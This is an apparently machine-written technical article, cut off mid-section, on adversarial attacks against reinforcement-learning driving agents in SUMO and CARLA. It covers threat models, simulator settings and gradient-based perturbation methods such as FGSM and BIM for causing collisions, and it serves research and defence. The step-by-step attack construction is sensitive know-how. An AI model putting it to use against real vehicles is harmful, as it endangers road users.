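# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning driving agents in traffic simulators, and the defences against them

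## How a learned driving agent works in a traffic simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many repetitions shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Researchers have applied it to highway driving, merging and crossing junctions, mostly in simulation, where crashes cause no injury or damage. The trained program, called a driving agent, controls one vehicle, the ego vehicle, among other traffic.

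An adversarial attack on a driving agent falsifies the data the agent receives without changing its program. For example, the attack may make the distance to an oncoming car appear slightly too large, or the car's speed slightly too low. The attacker, called the adversary, is usually a second program. It chooses these errors, called perturbations, so that the agent's response leads to a collision. Driving without any attack is called "clean" driving.

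*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, uses a common division of autonomous driving into perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar signals into estimates of what surrounds the car, planning chooses a course of action, and control carries it out through the motor, brakes and steering. The driving agents in most traffic-simulator experiments belong to planning because they start from finished estimates of where the other cars are. An attack on their input is therefore equivalent to corrupted output from perception, regardless of how it was corrupted.

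### Microscopic traffic simulation

Some traffic simulators treat traffic as a fluid, with a density and an average speed on each stretch of road. A microscopic simulator instead tracks the position and speed of every vehicle and updates them at short, fixed time steps. Two kinds of rule mainly determine how vehicles move. A car-following rule sets a vehicle's speed or acceleration from its own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. A lane-changing rule determines when a vehicle changes lanes, for instance to reach its exit or to pass a slower car. Other rules determine right of way at junctions.

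The intelligent driver model is a widely used car-following rule. It computes a vehicle's acceleration as

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like to hold, a its maximum acceleration and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. The remaining term, s\*, is the gap the driver wants, and it grows with the vehicle's speed and with the rate at which it is closing in. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the vehicle speeds up until v reaches v₀. Behind a slow lorry s shrinks towards s\*, the bracket turns negative and the vehicle brakes.

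SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is a free microscopic traffic simulator. An outside program can connect to it, read vehicles' positions and speeds, and set the speed of a chosen vehicle. Experimenters use this connection to let the driving agent control the ego vehicle while the other vehicles follow rules. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the intelligent driver model for the surrounding cars, and *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses SUMO's lane-changing model LC2013 for all vehicles. SUMO's built-in safety checks soften dangerous commands, so the agent's commands take full effect only if the experimenter has switched those checks off.

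The main alternative is CARLA, a simulator that renders a three-dimensional street and produces camera images and lidar scans from it. These are closer to what a real car's sensors deliver, but rendering takes computing time, and this kind of research needs many episodes. Wei and colleagues, for example, compare seven training methods, with five random seeds per method and 500 test episodes per seed. Their main comparison covers clean driving and three strengths of attack, so by those figures it takes 70,000 test episodes, not counting training.

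SUMO's other advantage is that the agent's input can be a short list of numbers. An experimenter can then see directly what a perturbation changed, such as a distance that went up or a speed that went down, which is much harder when the change is spread over a million pixels. However, a SUMO experiment does not establish whether real tampering with a camera or radar could produce that particular error. Some studies use both simulators. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses four urban scenarios in SUMO, including a left turn and a long route with roundabouts and highway driving, and two in CARLA, which add a pedestrian crossing and sudden emergency stops or cut-ins.

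### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At any moment the simulated world has a state, which includes the position and speed of every vehicle and the colour of any traffic light. The agent receives an observation, which is the part of the state that its sensors would deliver, possibly with errors. It responds with an action, such as an acceleration. The simulator then advances the world by one step and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish.

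Many papers call the agent's list of numbers its "state", which is easily confused with the true state of the road. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the true state, the clean observation that its adversary receives, and the perturbed observation that the agent receives instead. An attack on observations changes only the perturbed observation. The oncoming car stays where it was, and the harm comes entirely from the agent's response.

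The policy, written π, is the mapping from observations to actions. In the agents discussed here it is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's weights. The goal of training is a high return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards with later rewards counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 30 steps away still counts for about 74% of an immediate one. With a value that high, the agent has reason to give up some speed now to avoid a crash a dozen steps later.

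A value function predicts the return. The state-value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and the action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If a car is ten metres away and getting closer, Q should be lower for hard acceleration than for braking. Many algorithms train both an actor network, which holds the policy, and a critic network, which estimates a value function to evaluate the actor's actions.

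Three such algorithms recur in almost every experiment on attacked driving agents.

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects fresh episodes with the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) stores past experience in a buffer and reuses it, and it maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, which sustains exploration.
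- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) also reuses stored experience, but its policy gives one fixed action per observation, and it trains two critics and uses the lower estimate so as not to overrate an action.

PPO is "on-policy" because it learns only from what the current policy has just done. SAC and TD3 are "off-policy".

### The unprotected left turn

Much of the SUMO evidence on attacks comes from one research group at Beijing Jiaotong University. In nearly all of the group's work, the ego vehicle has to turn left through oncoming and crossing traffic at a junction without traffic lights. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) adds a second task, merging from a slip road onto a main road, but the left turn is the closest thing the field has to a standard test.

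The observation has 26 entries. Two are the ego vehicle's speed and heading. The other 24 describe the nearest vehicle within 200 metres in each of six directions (front, rear, front left, rear left, front right, rear right), with four numbers for each vehicle giving its relative distance, orientation, speed and direction of travel. The agent receives no information about anything else around it.

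The action is a single number, the ego vehicle's acceleration, between −7.6 and +7.6 m/s². Steering is not part of the task, since SUMO keeps the car on its lane. In *Less is More* the network outputs a value a between −1 and 1, and the speed changes by

v(t+1) = v(t) + a · 7.6 · Δt

with Δt the length of a time step. The paper gives no value for Δt. If it is one second, SUMO's default, then full braking and full acceleration lead to speeds 15.2 m/s apart after a single step, before the speed limits apply. The speed limit is 15 m/s, so one wrong action could make the difference between standing still and driving flat out.

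An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and each step earns

r = v / v_max − c

where v_max is 15 m/s and c is 1 if a collision occurs and 0 otherwise. A penalty of 1 looks mild, given that a single step at top speed earns as much. The real cost of a crash is that it ends the episode. Take a car that travels at a steady 13 m/s. It earns 0.87 per step and 26 over 30 steps, without discounting. If it crashes at step 17 it ends with 13.7, and of the 12.3 it has lost only 1 comes from the penalty. The averages that Fan and colleagues report in *Less is More* fit this arithmetic well: an agent trained with SAC collected 27.3 per episode in clean driving, and 14.4 under an attack that raised its collision rate to 98%.

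The same reward trains the agent to drive fast. The car in this example lost 2.6 in reward by waiting three steps for a gap, and a clean agent in these experiments averages about 13 m/s against a limit of 15 m/s. The agent has learned to take gaps at speed, which probably leaves it little room for error when its information is wrong.

New vehicles enter the simulation with a probability of 0.5 per second, so traffic varies between episodes. In a typical clean episode, the ego vehicle approaches the junction for about the first ten steps, and the six neighbours in its observation are mostly cars in its own and the adjacent lanes. Then cars on the other arms of the junction begin to fill the front-left and front-right entries. At each step the network takes in the 26 numbers and returns an acceleration. The car brakes lightly while an oncoming car is near, then accelerates once the distance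 to the next one is long enough. Around steps 15 to 20 it is in the middle of the junction, in the path of other traffic. After that it reaches its target lane and the danger is mostly over.

An agent that has learned to accelerate when the nearest crossing car is far away will also accelerate when a false distance makes a nearby car appear far away, and it then collides with that car in the middle of the junction.

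*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates the mechanism with an agent that brakes on the clean observation and accelerates on the perturbed one. The change can also be less abrupt. Fan and colleagues followed one test episode step by step in which the adversary also perturbed observations during the approach to the junction. Some of the resulting shifts had no immediate effect, but together they brought the car into the junction at the wrong moment. Every agent except the one trained with their own defence collided at around steps 15 to 20. Because this was a single episode with a fixed random seed, it shows how such a crash can build up but gives little evidence of how often this happens. To find effective perturbations, an adversary typically uses the gradient of the agent's network, which shows how the output acceleration responds to a small change in each of the 26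 inputs.

Two rates measure an agent's performance over many episodes. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle reaches the target lane without a collision, and the collision rate is the share in which it collides. They can add up to less than 100%, because the car can also run out of steps without crashing or arriving. A low collision rate alone is poor evidence of good driving, because an agent that never enters the junction would have a collision rate near zero and a success rate of zero.

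These rates vary a good deal between papers even before any attack. All three sets below come from the left turn at the same traffic density.

| Clean driving: success rate / collision rate | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, *Less is More* | 90% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 72% / 20% |
| Fan and colleagues, *Robust Driving Control* | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 74.4% / 22.3% |
| Wei and colleagues, *Sparse Threats* | 100% / 0% | 89.2% / 10.8% | 87.3% / 12.7% |

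Some of this variation comes from differences in training. The agents in *Less is More* trained for 12,000 steps, or about 400 full-length episodes, while those in *Robust Driving Control* trained for 3,000 episodes. Chance also plays a part. *Less is More* tests on 100 episodes, and in a sample of that size a true success rate of 90% can easily come out five points higher or lower. The papers also contain reporting errors. *Robust Driving Control* gives a clean success rate above 90% for all three algorithms in its text, but 74.4% for TD3 in its results table. An attacked agent's collision rate therefore means most when compared with the clean rate of the same agent in the same paper, since some agents drive poorly even without an attack, such as a TD3 agent that crashes in a fifth of its clean episodes.

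### Where the research came from

Attacks that make tiny changes to a learned system's input started with image classifiers. In the early 2010s researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture, and by 2015 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had published a fast way to compute such changes from the network's gradient. In 2017 Huang and colleagues applied that method to agents that play Atari video games. In 2018 Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer trained a driving agent against an adversary that interfered with its actions, and later work attacked the agent's observations. Demontis and colleagues note that researchers have so far tried only a subset of the classifier attacks on reinforcement learning, because adapting them is not straightforward. Unlike a classifier's mistake, a driving agent's mistake changes the traffic situation it faces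 at the next step, so an adversary can choose when to cause an error as well as which error to cause.

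## Preparing the simulation and stating the threat model

Experiments on attacked driving agents count crashes, so the simulator has to record one whenever the agent drives into another car. SUMO often fails to do this with its default settings. Its standard driver models avoid collisions, and several defaults prevent crashes, miss them, or remove the cars before the crash is counted. These faults can occur without an error message, and nearly all of them make a vulnerable agent look safe.

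### Making SUMO record the agent's crashes

The program that runs the agent sets the ego vehicle's speed through an interface called TraCI. By default, SUMO treats that speed as an upper limit and still slows the car when the car-following rule requires it or when the car must give way at a junction. An attack may therefore trick the agent into accelerating towards an oncoming car, but SUMO then brakes. The results show no collision, even though the perturbation changed the agent's action as intended.

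A single number, the speed mode, controls these checks. SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* page defines it as a sum of switches. Adding 1 keeps the car to a safe following speed, 2 and 4 hold it within its maximum acceleration and deceleration, 8 makes it give way to vehicles approaching the junction, and 16 makes it brake for red lights. The other two switches turn checks off. Adding 32 makes the car ignore vehicles already inside the junction, and 64 makes it ignore the speed limit. A speed mode of 0 therefore leaves these last two checks on, although it looks as if it turns everything off.

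| Speed mode | Checks still active | Effect on an attacked left turn |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (default) | All | SUMO brakes for the agent, and attacks appear to fail |
| 0 | Vehicles inside the junction, speed limit | The car still yields in the middle of the junction, where most crashes should happen |
| 96 | None | Every command takes effect, including physically impossible ones |
| 38 | Acceleration, deceleration and speed limits | The agent's errors take effect within the car's physical limits |

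SUMO's page lists the first three values, and 38 is calculated the same way (2 + 4 + 32). This value suits the left turn best, provided the experimenter also sets the ego vehicle's acceleration and braking limits to the 7.6 m/s² that the agent can command. Training and testing need the same mode, because an agent trained with the checks on was never penalised for accelerating at the wrong moment and may crash without any attack once they are off.

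A log of commanded and actual speeds quickly shows whether SUMO is overriding the agent, for example when the agent commands 13 m/s and the car stays at 4 m/s. The two logs may need to be shifted by one step, because during step n TraCI returns the speeds and positions of step n−1, while SUMO's output files for step n already hold its final state. A speed command stays in force until the program cancels it with a value of −1, as a reply to *A question about setSpeed command* (2021) on SUMO's mailing list points out. A program that skips a step therefore leaves the agent's last command in effect.

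SUMO can fail to record a crash even when the car obeys every command. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the default test measures gaps between vehicles on the same stretch of road. Cars that cross inside a junction go unchecked until the experimenter turns on the option `collision.check-junctions`, which looks for overlapping vehicle shapes. The option has no effect at junctions of the type "unregulated", which an experimenter might well choose to stop the other cars from braking. The road network also needs lanes inside the junction. Without them, according to SUMO's documentation on junctions, vehicles vanish at the stop line and reappear on the far side, so they cannot collide there. With any of these faults, the recorded collision rate in the junction stays near zero however strong the attack, while the graphical display shows cars overlapping or jumping.

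The same test can also count too many collisions. It registers one as soon as a car gets closer to the vehicle ahead than its minimum gap, which is 2.5 m by default, so an agent stopping 2 m behind a queue is recorded as a collision. Setting `collision.mingap-factor` to 0 restricts the count to physical contact.

SUMO's handling of collisions can cause a crash to be counted as a success. By default, SUMO moves the rear vehicle to the next stretch of its route, or removes it if it was already on the last one. In a left turn, the next stretch is the road the ego vehicle was trying to reach, so a program that checks only whether the car arrived will count a success. The setting that removes both vehicles causes a similar error if the program treats a missing car as one that has left the map. It is safer to use the setting that only issues a warning, check SUMO's list of collisions after every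 step, and end the episode at the first one that involves the ego vehicle. Signs of these errors include success and collision rates that add up to more than 100%, or a car that moves farther in one step than its speed allows.

Step length also matters. In SUMO's default step of one second, a car at 13 m/s moves 13 m, so a crossing car can pass straight through the ego vehicle's position between two checks. Steps of 0.1 s cut the jump to 1.3 m, but an episode of 30 steps then lasts only three seconds unless the agent acts at every tenth step. Shorter steps also cut the other drivers' reaction time to 0.1 s, because each vehicle reacts to the state of the previous step, and drivers that quick will avoid many crashes the agent should have caused. SUMO therefore has a separate setting for the interval between drivers' decisions. In *collision and teleporting vehicle*, a message to the mailing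 list, a user who had combined 0.1 s steps with a one-second decision interval reported many collisions where a two-lane road narrowed to one. Drivers can run into each other when the time gap they try to keep is shorter than the interval between their decisions. Collisions that do not involve the ego vehicle are a sign of this problem, since a run of ordinary traffic should have none.

The other drivers also protect the agent by braking for it. If an attack makes the ego vehicle pull out in front of a car that stops in time, the collision rate does not show the dangerous act. An agent that trains in such traffic may learn that others always yield. SUMO can make the surrounding drivers ignore a named vehicle, or ignore others with a chosen probability. Real drivers neither always prevent a crash nor ignore other vehicles completely, so this choice changes the meaning of every collision rate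 and belongs in the description of the experiment. SUMO can also output time to collision and braking rates, which show near misses that the collision count leaves out. In merging tasks, SUMO by default also lets the surrounding traffic adapt its speed to make room when the agent requests a lane change. Jakob (2018) warned in a mailing-list reply that this coordination may fail when a program also overrides the speed.

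Two short runs before training catch most of these errors. The first replaces the agent with a fixed command to accelerate, and the car should crash often in steady cross-traffic. The second runs the traffic without the ego vehicle, and there should be no crashes.

### The agent has to drive well first

Crashes that would have happened without an attack should not be attributed to it. In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues tested agents in light and heavy traffic as well as the medium traffic of their main test. After 12,000 training steps, the PPO agent collided in 32% of episodes without an attack in light traffic (a new vehicle with probability 0.3 per second) and in 6% in heavy traffic. TD3 collided in 16% to 20%. A safety-oriented algorithm called FNI-RL collided in at most 2% of episodes in the same settings, so the task itself does not force an agent to crash as often as PPO and TD3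 did.

A high collision rate without an attack makes it harder to measure what an attack adds. In light traffic, an attack that pushed the PPO agent towards randomly chosen actions at nearly every step gave a collision rate of 28%, below the 32% without an attack. Random actions are unlikely to improve driving, and with 100 test episodes a gap of four points is probably chance, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the random attack did any harm. The strongest version of the proposed attack reached 84%, but it caused only some of those collisions. The cleanest way to measure its effect is to run each episode with and without the adversary, using the same random seed, and count the episodes that change from a success to a collision.

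Poor training also makes defences look better than they are. Many defences include further training, and an agent that crashes in a third of its clean episodes would probably improve with more training of any kind. The undefended agent therefore needs as many training steps as the defended one.

Other researchers trained their agents for much longer. Xiong and Chang (*STA*, 2026) trained a PPO agent in CARLA for 440,000 steps and a SAC agent for 235,000. Without an attack, their collision rates were 6.8% and 2.8%. Wu, Lou and colleagues (*Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, 2025) started from three agents that all completed 30 test runs without a collision. The step counts are not directly comparable, because agents that drive from camera images need more training than one that reads 26 numbers. However, the collision rates without an attack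 can be compared, at least as a sign of whether training had finished.

### What the adversary can alter

A threat model states what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Demontis and colleagues also separate attacks by time: a training-time attack corrupts what the agent learns, while a test-time attack acts on an agent that has finished learning. The left-turn experiments concern test-time attacks on observations. In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues write the attack as

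s′_t = s_t + x_t·δ_t, with |δ_t| ≤ ε and Σ x_t ≤ Γ

where s_t is the clean observation at step t, s′_t the one the agent receives, and δ_t the perturbation. The switch x_t is 1 at steps where the adversary attacks and 0 elsewhere, ε bounds the size of the change, and Γ is the attack budget.

An adversary can also leave the observations alone and change the agent's actions. Wu and colleagues did this on a motorway in CARLA, where the ego vehicle overtakes six slower cars at 16 m/s. Their adversary adds an error δ_t to the agent's steering adjustment Δa_t, and the car smooths the result:

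a_t = 0.1·(Δa_t + δ_t) + 0.9·a_{t−1}

The largest error they allow is 1, the full range of the agent's own adjustment. They point out that this changes the steering command by at most 10% in one step. But if the adversary holds δ constant and the agent does not correct for it, the error accumulates to (1 − 0.9¹⁰)·δ, or 65% of δ, after ten steps, which take one second here. The adversary learned to attack while the ego vehicle was alongside another car. Using its own camera, it cut the driving reward of an agent that steers from images by 84%, from 346 to 55. The damage rose steeply between bounds of 0.25 and 0.75, so a test at a single bound could have made the agent look almost immune or almost helpless.

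The relative strength of sensor and action attacks can depend on how finely the agent controls the car. He and Mori, in *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, compared both kinds on an agent in the racing simulator TORCS. Errors in the sensor readings almost never caused a failure, whereas shifting the steering to a neighbouring level succeeded in about 60% or 78% of 50 runs, depending on how easily the attack triggered. He and Mori attribute this result to the agent's coarse steering, which has only five positions. A small sensor error rarely moves the steering from one position to the next, while the action attack does so every time. The left-turn agent chooses its acceleration from a continuous range, so even a small sensor error can change its action.

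A third kind of adversary drives another car. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, placed one at a T-junction in CARLA, where it learned behaviour, such as steering off the road while crossing, that confused two camera-based driving agents. In this attack the agent's observations are accurate but show something it never met in training, so a component that looks for manipulated observations has no manipulation to detect.

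The adversarial driver's reward must be designed carefully, because any car can cause a crash by ramming another. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) gives the adversary 1 point if only the ego vehicle collides, 0.5 if both do and −1 if only the adversary does. This favours luring the ego vehicle into a third car, but it still rewards hitting the ego vehicle directly. A crash that no driver could have avoided reveals little about the driving agent, so a study using such a reward should also report how many collisions were avoidable.

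Finally, the adversary can deliver true data late. The agents that Xiong and Chang attacked take two inputs, a camera image and a list of numbers for the car's speed and planned route. At each attacked step, the adversary replaces one input with the value it had ten steps earlier, so the agent receives genuine readings in a false combination. With at most 30 attacked steps in an episode of up to 50, the PPO agent's collision rate rose from 6.8% to 35.6%, and the SAC agent's rose from 2.8% to 18.2%.

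The delays worked because the adversary had learned when to use them and on which input. Delaying a random input at random steps gave the PPO agent a collision rate of 4.0%, no higher than without an attack. The most harmful type of attack also depends on the agent. DARRL, an agent trained to withstand errors in its observations, collided in 18.6% of episodes under the learned delays and in 32.2% under an attack that altered the observed values. The PPO agent collided in only 16.8% of episodes when the values were altered. Testing with only one type of attack can therefore rank agents in the wrong order.

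### What the adversary wants, knows and may spend

Minimising the agent's reward is the wrong goal for an adversary in the left turn, because it favours stopping the car over crashing it. A car that stands still for the whole episode earns nothing, while one that drives at 13 m/s and crashes at step 17 still earns 13.7. Fan and colleagues noticed this problem and rewarded their adversary only for collisions.

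Their results confirm that reward is a poor measure of danger. Under the random attack in medium traffic, the PPO agent averaged a reward of 16.9 and collided in 46% of episodes. Under the attack designed to cause collisions, it averaged a similar reward, 15.7, but collided in 96% of episodes. The random attack mostly slowed the car, from an average of 13.1 m/s to 9.8 m/s.

Papers usually describe the adversary's knowledge as white-box or black-box, but these labels leave out a lot. Fan and colleagues give their adversary only the agent's observations and actions, although the methods they use to compute perturbations normally need the network's gradients. Wu and colleagues also call their attack black-box, but their camera-based adversary needed about 60,000 steps of practice against the target agent. At 0.1 s per step, that is 1.7 hours of driving, with a crash whenever the attack works.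 Xiong and Chang trained theirs for 800,000 steps. No one could practise like this on a real victim's car, so the attacker must have a copy of the agent and a simulator that resembles the road. The number of practice steps is therefore part of what the attacker knows, as is its view of the traffic. Wu and colleagues tested a second adversary with only a motion sensor hidden in the car, and it did less damage, and less consistently, than the one with a camera.

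The attack budget, Γ, limits how many times the adversary may act in an episode. Fan and colleagues varied Γ from 5 to 10 steps against the FNI-RL agent. The adversary used only about three on average, with collision rates between 86% and 94%. An adversary free to attack at every step made about 17 attacks per episode and reached collision rates of 97% to 100%. Attacks at a few moments are therefore enough to cause most of the collisions, and even a budget of five gives a collision rate close to that of an unlimited attacker.

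Traffic density also limits how often an attack can cause a collision. Fan and colleagues also tested an adversary that sets the agent's action directly, so the attack does not depend on a perturbation producing the intended action. It caused collisions in 94% to 100% of episodes in medium traffic but only 70% to 84% in light traffic, probably because there was less often a car to hit. Their perturbation attack on the FNI-RL agent reached 64% to 66% in light traffic, which is close to what a budgeted adversary could achieve there and so does not show that the agent resisted the attack.

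### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) introduced the standard mathematical model of attacks on observations. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of observations the adversary may show when the true state is s. If perturbations are bounded by ε, B(s) contains every observation that differs from s by at most ε in each entry. The adversary is a rule ν that picks one observation, ν(s), from this set.

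In each step the road is in state s, the agent receives ν(s) and chooses an action, and the road then moves on from s. The value of a state for an agent with policy π is therefore

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | ν(s)) · Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The false observation appears only inside the policy. Everything else in the formula, including the reward R and the movement of the other cars, depends on the true state.

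Once the agent has finished training and its policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process of its own. Its actions are the false observations in B(s), its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the agent is part of the adversary's environment. A best attack exists, and reinforcement learning can be used to search for it. Fan and colleagues do this with PPO, but they reward the adversary for collisions instead and limit the number of attacks it can make. They also add the number of remaining attacks to its observations so that it can learn to save them. Fixing the victim's policy also works for other kinds of attack. Sharif and Marijan describe their adversarial car and its victim as players in a game that becomes a one-player problem once the victim's network is fixed, and Wu and colleagues use the same reasoning to train their steering attack.

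This search gives only a lower limit on the possible harm. If the trained adversary causes few collisions, the agent may be robust, or the adversary may have learned badly.

In an ordinary decision process, some fixed rule for mapping states to actions is at least as good as every other rule in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that a defending agent facing the strongest adversary may have no such rule, even if it can randomise its actions.

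For example, suppose a gap in traffic is either clear, where the agent should go, or blocked, where it should wait. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one 0, and the bound lets the adversary make either situation look like the other. Let p be the probability that the agent goes when it sees "clear", and q the probability that it goes when it sees "blocked". When the gap is clear, the adversary shows whichever picture makes the agent less likely to go, so the agent earns min(p, q) on average. When the gap is blocked, the adversary shows whichever makes it more likely to go, and the agent earns 1 − max(p, q). Always going earns 1 when the gap is clear and 0 when it is blocked, and always waiting does the reverse, so no choice of p and q is best in both situations. The two values add up to 1 − |p − q|, which is at most 1. If both situations are equally common, the agent therefore averages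 at most one half, which it could also earn by ignoring its observations.

Under smaller bounds, the agent confuses fewer situations, so the loss is smaller. The result also concerns agents that respond only to the current observation. An agent with a memory could notice that a car it saw approaching a second ago cannot have vanished, and many defences build on that idea. Zhang and colleagues' result does not rule out a good compromise, either. A defender can still look for the policy with the best average over the situations the car will meet, but must then decide how much delay in clear gaps to accept in exchange for fewer crashes in blocked ones.

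The left turn differs from this model only in that even the clean observation, which covers six neighbouring vehicles, leaves out part of the true state.

### What ε means on the road

To interpret a bound such as ε = 0.05, the reader needs to know how the observation is scaled. If the program divides distances by 200 m and speeds by 15 m/s, the largest values in the left-turn task, then 0.05 corresponds to 10 m and 0.75 m/s. If it instead maps distances of 0 to 200 m to the range −1 to 1, which is also common, the same ε allows a change of 5 m, and with no scaling it allows 5 cm.

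Fan and colleagues state the 200 m range and the 15 m/s limit in *Less is More*, but not the scaling or the value of ε. A reader therefore cannot tell whether their collision rates of up to 98% required errors of centimetres or tens of metres. He and Mori give sensor errors of 0.1 and 0.3 without converting them to metres or degrees, and Xiong and Chang give their delay in steps. Wu and colleagues come closest to physical units by giving the length of a step and the share of the steering command that the adversary can change.

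A crossing car that is 20 m away and drives at 13 m/s will arrive in 1.5 s. If the adversary adds 10 m to the distance, the agent's information implies an arrival in 2.3 s, which could easily make a gap that is too short look usable. Subtracting 0.75 m/s from the speed instead changes the implied arrival time by less than 0.1 s. At close range, almost all of the adversary's influence under this bound therefore comes from the distance entries, although ε is the same for all entries. An error of 10 m is also far larger than the ordinary ranging error of a car's radar or lidar. A small ε in images usually means a change that people cannot see, but here it allows a gross error in distance and a slight one in speed.

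Whether a real attacker matches such a bound depends on how the false data arrive. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list spoofing, which feeds a sensor false signals, and jamming, which drowns out the true ones. Demontis and colleagues add messages between vehicles and the links between components inside the car. These channels affect different entries among the left-turn agent's 26.

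| Channel | Entries it can change | Does a single ε describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed or jammed radar or lidar | Those of vehicles in the sensor's view | No. A phantom or missing car changes four entries by a large amount and leaves the rest alone |
| False messages from another vehicle | The four entries for the car the message describes | No. The sender can report any position, but has no access to the ego vehicle's own speed |
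| Falsified positioning or motion sensors | The ego vehicle's speed and heading, and every relative value computed from them | No. The errors move together |
| Compromised software between perception and planning | All 26 | In reach, yes. Nothing physical limits the size |

A single ε is too loose in some ways and too strict in others. The adversary can shift all 26 entries independently, so a car can appear 10 m too far away at one step and 10 m too close at the next while its reported speed stays the same. But the adversary cannot delete even one car or delay the data substantially. If the ego vehicle and an oncoming car approach each other at 26 m/s, data that are one second old put the distance wrong by 26 m, or 0.13 in scaled units. An agent that withstands every perturbation up to 0.05 is therefore not guaranteed to withstand such a delay.

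Only compromised software reaches every entry, and an attacker with that much control has just one reason to keep the changes small, which is to avoid detection. Wu and colleagues show how a bound could follow from this. They describe a detector that predicts each reading, squares the error of the prediction and raises an alarm when the average over a window of length t_w exceeds a threshold τ. An attack stays hidden as long as

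|δ| ≤ √(τ·t_w − e)

where e is the squared error that has already accumulated in the window. A strict threshold or a noisy sensor leaves the attacker less room. Because a real attacker would rarely know τ, Wu and colleagues test a range of bounds instead of computing one.

For experiments with numerical observations, listing the entries that the adversary can alter through the chosen channel and bounding each type in physical units would be more informative than giving a single ε. A threat model for the left turn might read as follows. After the agent has been trained, the adversary falsifies messages about one oncoming vehicle. It can change that vehicle's reported distance by up to 5 m and its reported speed by up to 1 m/s, for at most three seconds per episode. It has a copy of the agent and can practise on it for 100,000 steps, but it does not know about any defence. Its goal is to cause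 a collision.

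## Constructing attacks on the agent's observations

At a single step, the adversary has to find the perturbation within the bound ε that moves the agent's acceleration furthest in a useful direction, which it can calculate from the gradient of the agent's network. Over an episode, it also has to choose when to attack and which action to induce each time. Timing matters because a perturbation that changes the action a lot may still be harmless in the traffic at that moment. The adversary can use reinforcement learning to decide when to attack.

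### Perturbing a single observation

The gradient of the left-turn agent's action consists of 26 numbers, one for each entry of the observation. The number g_i is the amount by which the action rises per unit increase in entry i. A small perturbation δ therefore changes the action to about

π(s + δ) ≈ π(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₂₆δ₂₆

Each δ_i can take any value between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every entry moves by the full ε, upwards where g_i is positive and downwards where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised for image classifiers, computes this perturbation from a single gradient.

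The adversary can use FGSM with either of two objectives. It can look for the largest change of action:

maximise D(δ) = ‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖², with δ = +ε · sign(∇D)

Or it can pick a target action a\* and look for the smallest distance to it:

minimise J(δ) = ‖a\* − π(s + δ)‖², with δ = −ε · sign(∇J)

For the first objective, the calculation has to start from a small random perturbation. Without one, D is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction. If the agent's only action is its acceleration, the adversary can also try both raising and lowering it, and keep whichever attempt changes it more.

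The largest change in the agent's action is often not the most dangerous one. If the agent is about to accelerate through a clear gap, the largest change is hard braking, which may only delay the turn. With a target action, the adversary can push the agent to accelerate when a crossing car is near. The left-turn experiments therefore use J.

If a linear policy computes the action as a weighted sum of the 26 entries, and every weight is +0.5 or −0.5, FGSM with ε = 0.05 shifts the action by 26 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.65. An action of 1 stands for 7.6 m/s², so the shift is 4.9 m/s². An agent that would have braked gently at 2.3 m/s² now accelerates at 2.6 m/s².

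Random errors of the same size change the action far less, because most of them cancel out. Independent uniform noise between −0.05 and +0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.05/√3, or about 0.029, in each entry. The action then has a standard deviation of √26 × 0.5 × 0.029 = 0.074, or about 0.56 m/s². FGSM changes the action nearly nine times as much. For n equal weights this ratio is √(3n), so it grows with the number of inputs and would be about 1,700 for an image with a million values. An agent that copes well with sensor noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

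The shift also depends on how many entries the adversary can falsify. If it can falsify only the four numbers that describe one car, the same policy's output shifts by 4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.1, or 0.76 m/s². Most published collision rates for the left turn assume that the adversary can falsify all 26 entries.

### Repeating the step

A real policy is not linear, so its gradient changes as the perturbation grows. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

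δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇J(δ)), −ε, +ε)

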